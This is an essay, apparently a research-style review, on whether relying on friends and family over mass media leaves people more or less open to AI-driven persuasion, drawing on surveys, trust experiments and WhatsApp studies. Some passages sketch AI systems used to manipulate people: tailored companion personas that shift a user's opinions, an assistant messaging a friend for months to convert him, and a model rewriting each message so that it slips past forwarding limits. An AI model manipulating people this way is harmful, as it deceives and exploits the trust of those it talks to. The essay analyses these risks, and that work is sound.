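# Does relying on personal contacts instead of mass media make people more or less vulnerable to AI persuasion?

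## The shift of trust to personal contacts, and the two predictions about it

Epistemic retreat means relying less on mass media and public institutions, and more on people one knows, when deciding what to believe. Someone in retreat might stop watching the evening news, stop believing the health ministry, and settle questions about vaccines or elections by asking a sister who is a nurse or a group chat of old schoolfriends. A personal trust network consists of the relatives, friends, neighbours, coworkers and private groups whose word a person tends to accept.

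Relying on personal contacts is an old habit, but artificial intelligence has made its consequences harder to predict. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write persuasive text and hold long conversations at very low cost, and related programs can copy a person's voice. People who no longer listen to strangers may avoid most of this, or they may believe any message that appears to come from someone they know. Writers on AI have made both predictions, with decent reasons for each.

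Retreat is easy to confuse with two conditions that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear certain relevant voices, often by accident, for example because everyone they follow shares their politics. In an echo chamber, people may hear outside voices but have learned to regard them as dishonest or malicious. Members give each other extra credence, and to belong they must hold certain core beliefs, including that outsiders are untrustworthy. New information can end an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the leaders have often warned members that outsiders would say exactly this.

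Relying on personal contacts can lead to an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber, but it is not the same as either. A person who swaps a newspaper for a family chat may stop hearing some voices without becoming hostile to them, and some families disagree about politics. The devoted audience of a national broadcaster can also be an echo chamber of millions, even if none of them rely on people they know.

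News avoidance is also different, because people who avoid the news may not replace it with anything. In July and August 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,036 American adults for *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026). Of these, 64% said they had at some point felt the need to limit how much news they consumed about government and politics because of overload or fatigue. Renée DiResta's *Crisis of Trust 2026* (2026) cites an international figure from 2025 that 40% of people sometimes or often avoid the news. Many of them presumably still believe the news when they do see it.

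General cynicism is distrust of everybody. Of the fifteen sources of information about the government that AP-NORC listed, public television and radio was the most trusted, but only 27% of respondents trusted it a great deal or quite a bit. Thorough cynics also have little generalised trust, which is the belief that most people, including strangers, deserve to be trusted. They may distrust even their relatives. People who have retreated to personal contacts, by contrast, still trust those close to them.

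### How far trust has moved

The most quoted measurement comes from the Trust Barometer, an international survey that the public relations firm Edelman has run for 26 years. Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025. It reported a net change in trust of +11 for "my neighbors, family and friends", −11 for major news organisations and −16 for national government leaders.

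Those numbers are differences between two percentages, as the slides of Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) show. Edelman first asked people in 27 countries, not including China, whether big events of the past five years, such as inflation, the pandemic and the spread of misinformation, had affected their trust in other people or in institutions. 95% said yes. It then asked this 95% how their trust in different groups had changed as a result. For neighbours, family and friends, 29% had gained trust and 18% had lost it. For major news organisations, 24% had gained trust and 35% had lost it. More than half therefore reported no gain or loss of trust in the people around them.

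The question also depends on memory. Someone who dislikes newspapers today will probably say that they lost trust in them, whether or not they trusted them five years ago. Researchers would learn more by comparing the same people's answers in 2021 and 2026. That would also show whether the people who lost trust in the news are the ones who now trust their friends more, which Edelman's published percentages can't show.

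Edelman asks every year whether people trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations to do what is right. Average trust across the four rose from 56% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. That change shows little sign of a collapse, but one year can't refute a claim about five years. The average also includes countries such as China and the United Arab Emirates, both at 80%, where DiResta suspects that some respondents hide their real opinions and that tight control of information keeps trust high.

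Edelman has a commercial interest here because it sells communications advice, and in its barometer it recommends that employers and chief executives act as "trust brokers" between groups that distrust each other. It was also telling this story in 2005, when, as DiResta points out, its theme was "Trust Shifts from Authorities to Peers". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the same result from another source.

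One of Edelman's own findings is evidence against a simple shift of trust from institutions to personal contacts. The firm classes 70% of its respondents as "insular", meaning hesitant or unwilling to trust people whose values, sources or background differ from their own. These respondents should be the most likely to trust only their own circle, but according to Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), 74% of them trust scientists and 70% trust teachers, while 61% trust neighbours, 48% trust journalists and 43% trust government leaders. They seem to have lost trust in particular institutions while still trusting experts.

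In the 2026 edition of an annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford University, 37% of people agreed that they can trust most news most of the time. *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), a summary by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that this was three points fewer than the year before, and that trust fell in 38 of the 48 markets surveyed. It also reports that social media and video networks have, on average, overtaken both television and news websites as sources of news, although only 22% of people trust the news they find on social media and 20% trust news in AI answers. Social media feeds mix friends with many strangers, so someone who drops the newspaper for video creators has left the mass media in one sense but has not retreated to people they know.

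The United States has a much longer record. Since the 1970s, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much trust and confidence they have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* reports that between 68% and 72% expressed confidence in that first decade, 53% in 1997, and 28% in 2025. The latest reading, from September 2026, is about a third (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) puts it at 33% and attributes the rise to Republicans, who went from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats slipped from 51% to 50%.

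Other American figures show the same recovery. The Pew Research Center asks how much people trust the information they get from national news organisations, and counts those who answer "a lot" or "some". Eddy (2026), in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, reports 76% in 2016, 56% in September 2025 and 62% in September 2026. Pew's level is nearly twice Gallup's, probably mostly because "some" trust is easy to grant. Pew's figure also fluctuates. It was 67% in March 2025, eleven points higher than six months later, so the latest rise may not last.

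Some of this shift in trust depends on which party holds power. In AP-NORC polls, the share of people with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies tell them about the government fell 30 percentage points among Democrats and rose 22 points among Republicans between 2024 and 2026. People whose trust returns when their party wins have not permanently changed how they decide what to believe.

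There is less evidence about trust in friends and family than about trust in institutions, and some of it casts doubt on the theory that people are turning from institutions to personal contacts. In the AP-NORC poll, only 12% of respondents were extremely or very likely to consider something factual because their friends and family think it is true, compared with 17% for verification by the media and 49% for verification by scientists. The poll also asked where people generally go first to check whether a piece of news about the midterm elections is true. An internet search was the most common answer, at 37%, while 5% chose a friend or family member.

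People may underestimate how much their friends and family influence their beliefs, and few would report that influence to a pollster. Personal contacts are also a common source of news. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that 45% of Americans had heard news from a friend, relative or acquaintance in the past month, more than the 39% who had got it from news websites. Still, the long fall in trust in the American media is well documented, whereas the evidence that people rely more on personal contacts comes largely from one survey question, which asked them to recall how they had changed. The shift to personal contacts is probably real for a minority and slight for most people.

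### Why retreat might protect people

People who read only what their friends send them are harder for a propagandist to reach. Mass manipulation depends on getting a message to many people with little effort. One post on a public platform can reach a million strangers, but the same message gets into a million family chats only if someone in each family shares it.

A more radical version of this idea appears in online forums about the risks of AI. AI systems might become so persuasive that merely reading a stranger's argument is dangerous, because an AI may have tailored it to change that particular reader's mind. The obvious defence would be to withdraw into an "info bubble" of trusted humans and AIs, and to block all outside communication.

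Others in those discussions think a milder version would be enough. An attacker usually can't force anyone to read a message, so people could ignore strangers by default and have their own software inspect messages first and warn them of each one's likely purpose. They could also require unknown senders to put down a deposit, forfeited if the message did harm. Supporters of the software hope that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so that a defender with an equally good AI can keep up. But ordinary people may not have an AI as good as the attacker's.

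A second line of thought starts from how people already behave online. Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the funding site Kickstarter, compared the public internet to a dark forest, which seems lifeless at night because the animals keep quiet for fear of predators. Users who are tired of advertisers, trolls and public shaming have likewise gone quiet in public and moved to newsletters, group chats and invitation-only forums. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, calls these places the "cozyweb" and argues that a mature private group has its own jokes, vocabulary, history and sense of whom to listen to, which nobody can reconstruct from outside. Language models learned a vast amount, mostly from the old public internet, but they have no access to what such groups are talking about now.

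If that is right, an AI posing as a member would soon be detected. But Rao's point is about what models learn in training, and a model can also use text it is given later. Any member can paste a month of messages into a chatbot or add an AI assistant to the group, which gives the model the jokes and history to imitate. Rao denies that this gap in the models' knowledge is a temporary engineering limitation, but supports the claim with a comparison to black holes and offers no measurements. The essay is more useful as a description of why people withdraw than as evidence that the places they withdraw to are secure.

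### Why retreat might expose them

Most of the opposite case comes from *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes from the time of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Barnes first concedes that short attempts at persuasion by people we have no reason to trust don't work very well. Our ancestors had much to gain from manipulating others and much to lose from being manipulated, Barnes argues, so evolution shouldn't have left many easy tricks. The evidence in the essay is consistent with this. About 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda that Barnes had seen were small, about one or two percentage points of the vote.

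This concession weakens the first prediction, because if broadcasts from strangers barely persuade anyone, a person who shuts them out is not much safer.

Human persuaders have too little time with each person, according to Barnes. A canvasser gets only a few minutes on the doorstep. Barnes thinks that friends and partners, who can have years with someone, probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do, but admits that good data on this are hard to get. An AI could talk to millions of people for hours a day as a companion, tutor, therapist or assistant, so it wouldn't need superhuman eloquence to have a large effect.

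Barnes imagines a developer tailoring an AI persona to one individual, who can talk to it as much as they like. The persona counts as successful if, after some months, there is an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and that it sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Unlike with a real partner, someone else chooses the persona's opinions. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that this would become feasible well before AI could make long-range strategic plans, and called that number "very made-up".

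Training such a system looked affordable even then. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars pays for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and the developer can ask participants after each one what they now think. Barnes also notes that this plan is flawed because what people say right after a conversation may differ from both what they really believe and what they will believe a month later.

People also lower their guard with those they know. Many already treat a clever argument from a stranger as a threat, and decide whom to believe by looking for signs that the speaker is friendly and belongs to their own group. This rule is sensible as long as outsiders find those signs hard to fake. Barnes thought machine learning would be good at faking group membership and empathy. Someone who has retreated to personal contacts relies on this rule more than a newspaper reader does, so they stand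 to lose more if it stops working.

The attacker can even be a real friend of the target. Forum contributors have described a man who tells his AI assistant to write to a friend in his name, over months if necessary, until the friend converts to his ideology and begins to spread it. The friend's own software could flag remarks that the man wouldn't naturally make, but it would also flag sincere changes of mind, and the two of them would slowly lose the ability to learn from each other.

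Barnes expects people who fear manipulation by other people's AIs to limit themselves and their children to material that matches their own ideology. If they do, AI persuasion would both cause this retreat and exploit it, which may create a feedback loop. In the extreme case, the result would be isolated communities that can hardly cooperate.

### Reach, acceptance and correction

The two predictions clash less than they appear to, because they are largely about different quantities. People who expect retreat to protect are thinking about how often an attempt at influence gets through. People who expect it to expose are thinking about what happens once it has. It helps to split the harm from an attempt into separate terms:

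harm per attempt = reach × acceptance × (1 − correction)

Reach is the chance that the attempt gets to a person. Acceptance is the chance that a person who receives the message believes or acts on it. Correction is the chance that someone talks the person out of the falsehood before it does harm. The result is the probability that one attempt on one person ends in harm.

In this example, all the numbers are invented. A false story is broadcast and reaches 60% of its targets. Only 2% of those believe it, since it comes from a stranger, and rival media or fact-checkers correct half of the believers in time. The same story sent through personal channels reaches only 5% of its targets, but 30% of those believe it, and somebody corrects just one believer in ten because few other people see the message.

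| Invented case | Reach | Acceptance | 1 − correction | Harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Personal channel, easier to enter | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0135 |
| Personal channel, harder to enter | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0027 |
| Personal channel, easier to enter, friends who correct | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.006 |

With a reach of 5%, the personal channel does more than twice as much harm as the broadcast. With a reach of 1%, it does less than half as much. The two do equal harm when reach in the personal channel is 0.006 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9), or about 2.2%. Whether relying on personal contacts makes people more or less vulnerable therefore depends on how easily an attacker can enter the personal channel, and a difference of a few percentage points is enough to reverse the result.

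The last row shows that correction matters as well as ease of entry. If friends and relatives catch 60% of accepted falsehoods instead of 10%, the easily entered channel is no worse than the broadcast. It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. A private message escapes public fact-checkers, but a relative who knows better may see it and correct it. The acceptance rate is also uncertain, since it depends partly on whether people who distrust institutions are harder or easier to fool in general.

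The formula also leaves out the number of attempts. An attacker who can make a hundred times as many attempts may do great damage even if very few succeed, and cheap automated conversation lets attackers try personal channels that no human propagandist would have had time for.

Measured values for these terms come mostly from randomised experiments, in which researchers decide by chance who receives a message. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, is therefore due to the message. Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in the sample, so if answers on a 100-point scale typically lie about 25 points from the average, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a move of 5 points. This figure measures how far opinions moved and can't be used directly in the formula as a probability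 of acceptance. In most persuasion experiments, the researchers also deliver the message themselves, which makes reach close to 100%, so the results don't show how often a real attacker's message would reach people.

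## Are people who distrust outsiders harder to fool?

People tend to assume that suspicious people are harder to fool. In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) asked 46 business students to imagine a company whose job applicants had been lying in interviews, and to choose which of two equally able managers, one trusting and one suspicious, should interview the next applicants. Thirty-nine chose the suspicious manager, mostly because they thought trusting people were gullible.

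The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi found the same opinion among students in Japan. He asked hundreds of them to compare people who believe the proverb that it is best to regard everyone as a thief with people who believe that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the social world. The first group seemed smarter to 66% of the students (Yamagishi, 2011, *Trust and Social Intelligence*). Yamagishi disagreed. He thought people who distrust strangers are more gullible when they do have to deal with them.

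The students and Yamagishi disagree about whether distrustful people accept more or fewer falsehoods. If the students are right that they accept fewer, retreating to personal contacts is safer than it seems. Yamagishi thinks they accept more whenever a deceiver reaches them.

### How a closed circle could weaken judgement

Yamagishi's argument starts from the distinction between trust and assurance that he and Midori Yamagishi drew in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). Assurance is confidence that someone will cooperate because they would lose too much by cheating. A village shopkeeper doesn't overcharge the neighbours, for example, because the whole village would hear about it. Trust is a favourable guess about someone whose incentives and character we don't fully know, such as a seller in a distant town.

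When people can't tell who will cheat them, they tend to stay with partners who have treated them well so far. *Trust and commitment formation* (Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 1995) reproduced this in a simulated market, where greater uncertainty made buyers and sellers more likely to commit to one partner. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, 1998) ran experiments in both countries and found that people with little generalised trust formed such commitments more often than trusting people did.

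Staying with a known partner is safe, but it means missing better offers from strangers. Yamagishi argues that people who deal only with committed partners also get little practice at judging whether someone is honest, so they don't become good at it. When they do take a chance on an outsider, they choose badly and get hurt, which seems to confirm their distrust, and they withdraw further. Yamagishi calls this a vicious cycle. Trusting people take more chances and sometimes get cheated, but they learn to recognize dishonest people in the process.

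This is close to a description of epistemic retreat if we replace trading partners with sources of information. But a trading partner who cheats loses future business, while a cousin who forwards a false story usually loses nothing and often believes it. Close ties give us some assurance that people won't lie to us, but much less that what they tell us is true. Someone who retreats to family and friends for information may therefore lose the practice that Yamagishi describes and get less safety in return than his buyers and sellers did.

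The 1994 study also included a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans trusted people in general more, and the Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. This fits the idea that closed networks and low generalised trust go together, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and the survey didn't measure how well respondents judged strangers.

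### Do trusting people spot more lies?

Yamagishi and his colleagues tested that skill in several ways. For two experiments in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998) gave people stories about a character who could act honestly or dishonestly, and asked how likely the character was to act honestly. Trusting readers gave higher estimates when they knew nothing about the character, but lowered them more than distrustful readers did when they also read something unfavourable. This suggests that trusting readers were paying attention, although people who start with a higher estimate also have more room to lower it.

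In *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi (1997) used real people instead of characters. Participants talked briefly face to face and played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They then guessed who had cooperated, and trusting participants guessed more accurately.

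When most players cooperate in a guessing game of this kind, someone who simply trusts everybody will score well without any insight. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, tried to allow for this. They had 107 first-year psychology students, all women at one Japanese university, decide how much of 500 yen to put into a common pot, which the experimenters would double and share out equally. Each student then looked around the table at her group of 11 to 16 people, whom she had known for about three months, and guessed who had contributed at least half.

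On average the students were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Those with higher generalised trust tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.22, which means differences in trust accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy. The correlation stayed about the same after Hashimoto and colleagues adjusted for personality, each student's tendency to guess "cooperator", and the number of actual cooperators. Still, a correlation this small from one class of students is weak support for a general theory.

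Carter and Weber found a far stronger relationship. They filmed business students in mock interviews for a real job and told half of them to tell at least three substantial lies. All interviewees would earn an extra 20 dollars if a supposed expert in lie detection believed them. Another 29 participants filled in Yamagishi's trust questionnaire and, some days later, watched four honest and four dishonest interviews. Their trust scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of liars they caught, but only at 0.12 with the number of honest candidates they recognised, which is no clear relationship. Distrustful participants were as confident as trusting ones in their judgements of the liars, and seemed somewhat more willing to hire the liars.

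Carter and Weber had predicted this difference between lies and truths. Believing a liar is painful and memorable, but people seldom find out when they have wrongly disbelieved an honest person, so experience should teach them more about lies than about truths.

But 29 people and four liars make a very small sample. By the standard calculation, a correlation of 0.54 among 29 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that the result depended on something peculiar to those four liars. The size of the correlation is also a reason for doubt. Carter and Weber cite a pooled analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people correctly classified 54% of statements, spotting 47% of lies and 61% of truths. A later analysis by the same researchers found that individuals differ very little in this ability, which leaves little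 for trust to explain.

The finding did not replicate in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)* by Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), where generalised trust did not predict accuracy in detecting lies. Accounts of the study disagree about whether trust predicted truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that it did not. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* (2025), by researchers in Basel and Dublin, reports that trusting people showed more truth bias. If the second account is correct, distrustful people believe fewer lies only because they believe fewer statements overall, true or false.

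The Basel and Dublin researchers looked for this tendency in three studies with 679 participants and didn't find it. In the first study, 265 British participants answered questions about trust and then, in a separate session, judged 37 statements that most people can't check from memory, such as that drinking alcohol lowers core body temperature. Distrustful participants expected other people to lie more often, but they called about as many statements true as trusting participants did. The result was the same when the researchers added social cues or a courtroom setting. A statement about alcohol on a blank screen gives people little reason for suspicion, though, and the results might be different for a message from somebody with an obvious motive to lie.

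Making people suspicious on a particular occasion does seem to change what they believe. Stel and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* and found that suspicion consistently reduced truth bias, but its effect on accuracy varied. In some experiments, suspicious people caught more lies but also rejected more truths. Levine's commentary, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), agreed that distrust gets in the way of correct judgements, but doubted their explanation that distrustful people rely more on false signs of lying.

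When most messages are honest, people who often reject true ones lose a lot of good information. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages a person receives are false, and the person judges them at the average rates Carter and Weber cite. They reject about 5 of the false messages and 35 of the 90 true ones, so nearly nine in ten of the messages they reject are true. Laboratory rates won't carry over exactly to everyday life, where people know much more about the speaker. But a person who becomes more suspicious without becoming more accurate will mostly be rejecting good information, such as a real warning from a bank or a health service.

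Even if trusting people were better judges of others, that wouldn't show that withdrawing from outsiders harms people's judgement. Carter and Weber point out that causation could run either way. Trusting people may learn from their betrayals, as Yamagishi thinks, but people who are already good at reading others can trust them at less risk. A third factor, such as intelligence, could also produce both. A study covered in Popular Science's *Strong Link Established Between Trust and Intelligence*, based on a long-running American survey, linked intelligence to generalised trust. Someone who withdraws today would become easier to fool in a few years only if people learn from dealing with strangers. To find out, researchers would have to follow people as their circles shrink and test them repeatedly, which none of these experiments did.

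On present evidence, both the students and Yamagishi were probably wrong about skill. Distrustful people may listen to fewer strangers, so fewer attempts to fool them get a chance to work, but there is no good reason to think they are better or worse than others at judging the strangers they do listen to.

### How people who distrust the news decide what to believe

All these experiments measured trust in strangers, but someone can distrust journalists and still think that most people are decent. The Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* is one of the closest studies of what people who distrust the news do. In December 2021 and January 2022, its researchers interviewed 100 people by video in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, all with below-average trust in news and interest in politics. The participants described what was on their screens as they used Facebook, WhatsApp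 or Google, so the researchers could watch them decide instead of relying on their memory.

Most of them saw little news and didn't miss it. When some did appear, they rarely clicked through to the source, and judged it from whatever was visible. The researchers identified six kinds of cue:

- what people already thought of news in general or of that news brand
- which friends or relatives had shared the item or reacted to it
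- whether the headline sounded like clickbait
- the pictures, which many treated as important evidence
- whether the item looked like advertising
- features of the platform, such as labels or the order of search results

On Facebook and WhatsApp, the person who shared an item often influenced whether people believed it, and could also determine whether they saw it at all. Ricardo, a 20-year-old Brazilian, rarely came across news on Facebook unless someone he knew personally had shared it. In such cases, a friend both shows him the item and can make him more likely to believe it. Someone could therefore deceive Ricardo indirectly by getting a careless friend of his to pass on a false story.

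The interviewees' scepticism was also uneven. Many took unfamiliar sources with a "pinch of salt", but used Google to check stories they cared about and came away more confident that they could tell true from false. Some thought that platforms employed experts to decide by hand which information people should see. Instead of editors, they now relied on companies whose methods they didn't understand. They also trusted pictures, which is riskier now than when they were interviewed, before AI image generators were widely available.

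A hundred interviews can show which cues people use, but not how often those cues mislead them. The researchers also chose people with little interest in politics, so they found more indifference than anger. People who follow politics closely and believe that journalists lie to them may behave differently.

People who distrust the news media may not turn to their friends instead. Rasul, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *When Distrust Shapes News Choice*, surveyed 1,005 American adults and found that those who thought the news media spread falsehoods, whether by mistake or on purpose, got less news from television and newspapers and more from YouTube and TikTok. If the distrust came first, which a single survey can't establish, it may have left these people more exposed to strangers than before.

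Distrustful people may also be good at a particular kind of judgement. Makimoto, Oki and colleagues (2022), in *人間性の見極めに関する実験的検討* ("an experimental study of judging character"), suggest that people with low generalised trust judge strangers by their relationships, meaning whom they know and which group they belong to, while trusting people study the individual. This is only a hypothesis, but it is consistent with how the Reuters Institute's interviewees treated shared news. Judging by relationships does not, however, protect against someone who has already befriended the right people.

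### How manipulators counterfeit the signs of trustworthiness

None of us can check everything we are told, so we look for signs that a source deserves belief. In *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Porter (2024) takes three such signs from research on trust in organisations: ability (the source is competent in the matter at hand), benevolence (it wishes us well) and integrity (it follows principles we accept). Porter argues that a manipulator can fake all three, and that the people who fall for this needn't be stupid or careless, because they are looking for the right kinds of evidence and the manipulator has planted it.

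The manipulator first persuades people that ignoring some danger would be foolish, which gives them a reason to look for a guide. To fake competence, the manipulator then invites them to check a claim that is nearly true. The American broadcaster Alex Jones said that the US government had used bombs on its own troops to turn them gay, and told listeners to search for the story. Those who did would find respectable newspapers reporting that the Pentagon had once tried to develop such a weapon. None reported that anyone had used it, but a listener could easily conclude that Jones was right.

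Flat-earth forums go further by teaching visitors to do a calculation themselves. It supposedly proves that nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the earth were round. The forums then show them such a photograph. The arithmetic may be correct and the photograph real, but the assumption connecting them is wrong, and visitors who have just checked everything else are unlikely to question it.

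Benevolence and integrity are easier to fake because they depend mainly on how someone behaves towards the audience. Cults give recruits lots of attention and affection, and manipulative broadcasters flatter listeners by telling them they are among the few who can see the truth, or claim to be protecting them from harm. To fake integrity, they can tell emotional stories about making great personal sacrifices for their principles. These stories are easy to invent, and people treat such sacrifices as good evidence of character.

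Porter's examples are human, but a chatbot can already produce many of the same signs. It can answer fluently on most subjects, guide someone through a calculation, and stay patient and attentive for hours. It has more difficulty producing evidence that takes years to build up. A sister who has told inconvenient truths for thirty years has shown her benevolence and integrity in a way that no new acquaintance can match. This is the best argument for relying on personal contacts, but it doesn't extend to ability. The same sister may know nothing about vaccines, and people who believe her because she loves them are treating evidence of her benevolence as evidence of her ability.

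Porter also argues that fact-checking often fails once people trust a manipulator, because they then have a reason to doubt a broadcaster who contradicts him. He recommends attacking that trust, for example by showing that the manipulator doesn't care about the audience, and calls this "trust undercutting". On this account, faked trustworthiness both raises acceptance and lowers correction. But Porter reasons from cases and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. He also cites research in which fact-checks did weaken people's false beliefs.

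### Do people who distrust the media trust AI more?

People who have given up on journalists might welcome AI chatbots because they seem to have no politics, or distrust them as another product of powerful institutions, and the thin evidence favours neither possibility. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. In the survey, 37% said they trusted political information from traditional media most of the time or just about always, compared with 20% for social media and 12% for AI chatbots. More than half said they almost never trusted political information from chatbots.

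Shin doesn't break down trust in AI by trust in the media, but the results by party offer some indirect evidence of how the two are related. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with roughly one in four Republicans. Yet only about one in ten people in every group trusted chatbots, and similar shares had used them for political information in the previous week (19% of Democrats, 20% of independents and 22% of Republicans). If distrust of the media strongly pushed people towards AI or away from it, Democrats and Republicans would probably differ more in how much they trust or use chatbots.

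However, party is only a rough proxy for distrust of the media. Within each party, people who distrust the media could still trust chatbots more than others do, and other differences between the parties could hide this pattern. Trust in AI differs more clearly by age. Among adults under 30, 17% trusted AI, compared with 6% of those 65 and over, although about four in ten people in every age group trusted traditional media.

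People's stated trust in AI may also be a poor guide to how easily it can persuade them. Of the 682 respondents who had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, only 33% had used one to look for political information, while 41% had asked one for personal advice. Someone who would never ask a chatbot about an election may still regularly take its personal advice.

Persuasion experiments are a better test because they measure whether people change their minds. In a trial that Costello and colleagues published in 2024, conversations with a chatbot weakened many participants' belief in conspiracy theories, so an AI can persuade some people who reject official accounts. But people who believe a conspiracy theory don't necessarily rely on friends and family, and may have got the theory from strangers online.

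No AI persuasion trial seems to have recruited people because they distrust the media but trust their personal contacts. Dividing an ordinary sample by trust in institutions would be only a partial substitute. People with low trust also differ from others in party and often in many other ways, and anyone who signs up for such a study has already agreed to listen to the AI. The people who have withdrawn most from outside sources would be the least likely to take part. A better trial would select people according to whom they rely on for information, give some of them an argument from a chatbot and others the same argument from a friend, and compare how much each group believed it.

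### What people lose when they leave the news

Someone who stops following the news avoids any falsehoods in it, but also misses facts that would help them judge what a friend sends them. In a field experiment in France and Germany, Sacha Altay and colleagues had some participants follow news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks, while others followed accounts about other subjects. Those who followed the news learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true stories from false ones, and came to trust the news more.

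This fits one part of Yamagishi's argument, since people judged better after more contact with outside sources. The reason is probably that they knew more about recent events, rather than that they had a general talent for detecting liars. A person who already knows what happened this week can recognise a false version of it, whoever sends it and however honest they seem.

People who stop following the news won't necessarily lose what those participants gained. The participants had agreed to follow news accounts, which someone who thinks journalists lie might refuse to do, and people with well-informed friends may pick up the main facts anyway. The loss is likely to be greatest in a social circle where everyone has stopped following the news, because nobody is well placed to notice when a story is false.

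## WhatsApp before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa

Some people who get news from friends and family have not rejected journalists. In Brazil, India and South Africa, people use the messaging app WhatsApp to talk to relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and they receive political news and rumours there too. In South Africa, 84% of the population uses it, according to *South Africa*, a briefing from the German foreign policy institute DGAP.

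Before recent elections, researchers paid some users to see less of what circulates on WhatsApp and invited others to join political groups. The experiments measured how receiving more or fewer messages through private channels affected people's beliefs. They weren't about AI, but an AI-made falsehood would have to travel through the same channels.

### Why a false claim is hard to answer on WhatsApp

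On Facebook or X, an algorithm helps decide what each user sees, and much of it comes from journalists, politicians and influencers with a public following. WhatsApp has no such feed. Messages appear in the order they arrive and move between chats only when somebody forwards them. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* that the most viral items are usually videos, images and audio clips with no information about who made them. The recipient sees only who forwarded the clip. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, explained in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* (2018) that it labels forwarded messages so that people realise the sender didn't write them.

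WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that only the devices of the sender and the recipients can read them, which means Meta can't scan chats for false claims and remove them. Users can't correct a claim publicly either, as they can on X, where a stranger can reply to a false post and later readers will see the correction. On WhatsApp, the same video may be in thousands of chats at once. Group members rarely debunk such videos, and someone who does so in one chat has no way to reach the others.

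WhatsApp can still slow messages down and reduce their reach without anyone having to read them. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) explains that a user can forward a message to at most five groups, and to only one if it has already been forwarded many times. But these limits rely on counting how often people forward the same message. If a propagandist had a language model write a new version for each group, each version would start with a forwarding count of zero.

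Much of what arrives on WhatsApp doesn't come from close contacts. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected messages from 164 groups to which 31 men in an Indian village belonged. About 16% of the groups were for family or friends. Caste and Hindu religious groups made up 13% of the groups but contributed 40% of the viral messages. India's ruling party, the BJP, reportedly runs at least 5 million WhatsApp groups and can spread a message across the country within 12 minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*. WhatsApp is therefore partly a network of trusted personal contacts and partly a broadcasting system that relies on volunteers.

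### Three weeks without videos in Brazil

Ventura and colleagues recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They paid a randomly chosen group to switch off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio, and not to open any by hand, from three weeks before the vote until three days after it. Participants still received text messages and didn't have to quit the app, which many Brazilians need for work and family. The researchers monitored compliance closely, apparently by checking how much data WhatsApp had used on each phone.

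A few days after the election, participants looked at eight headlines, of which four were true and four were false rumours from the campaign (Ventura and Tucker, 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). They said whether they had seen each headline before and whether they thought it was true.

Those who had avoided images, videos and audio recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also recalled fewer true stories, but that drop was considerably smaller. Private chats evidently brought many people rumours that they wouldn't otherwise have seen or remembered. Yet on average the participants who had avoided this content were no better at telling the true headlines from the false ones. There was also no measurable difference in polarisation, whether in how participants felt about supporters of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, in their willingness to engage with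 those supporters, or in their views on several policies.

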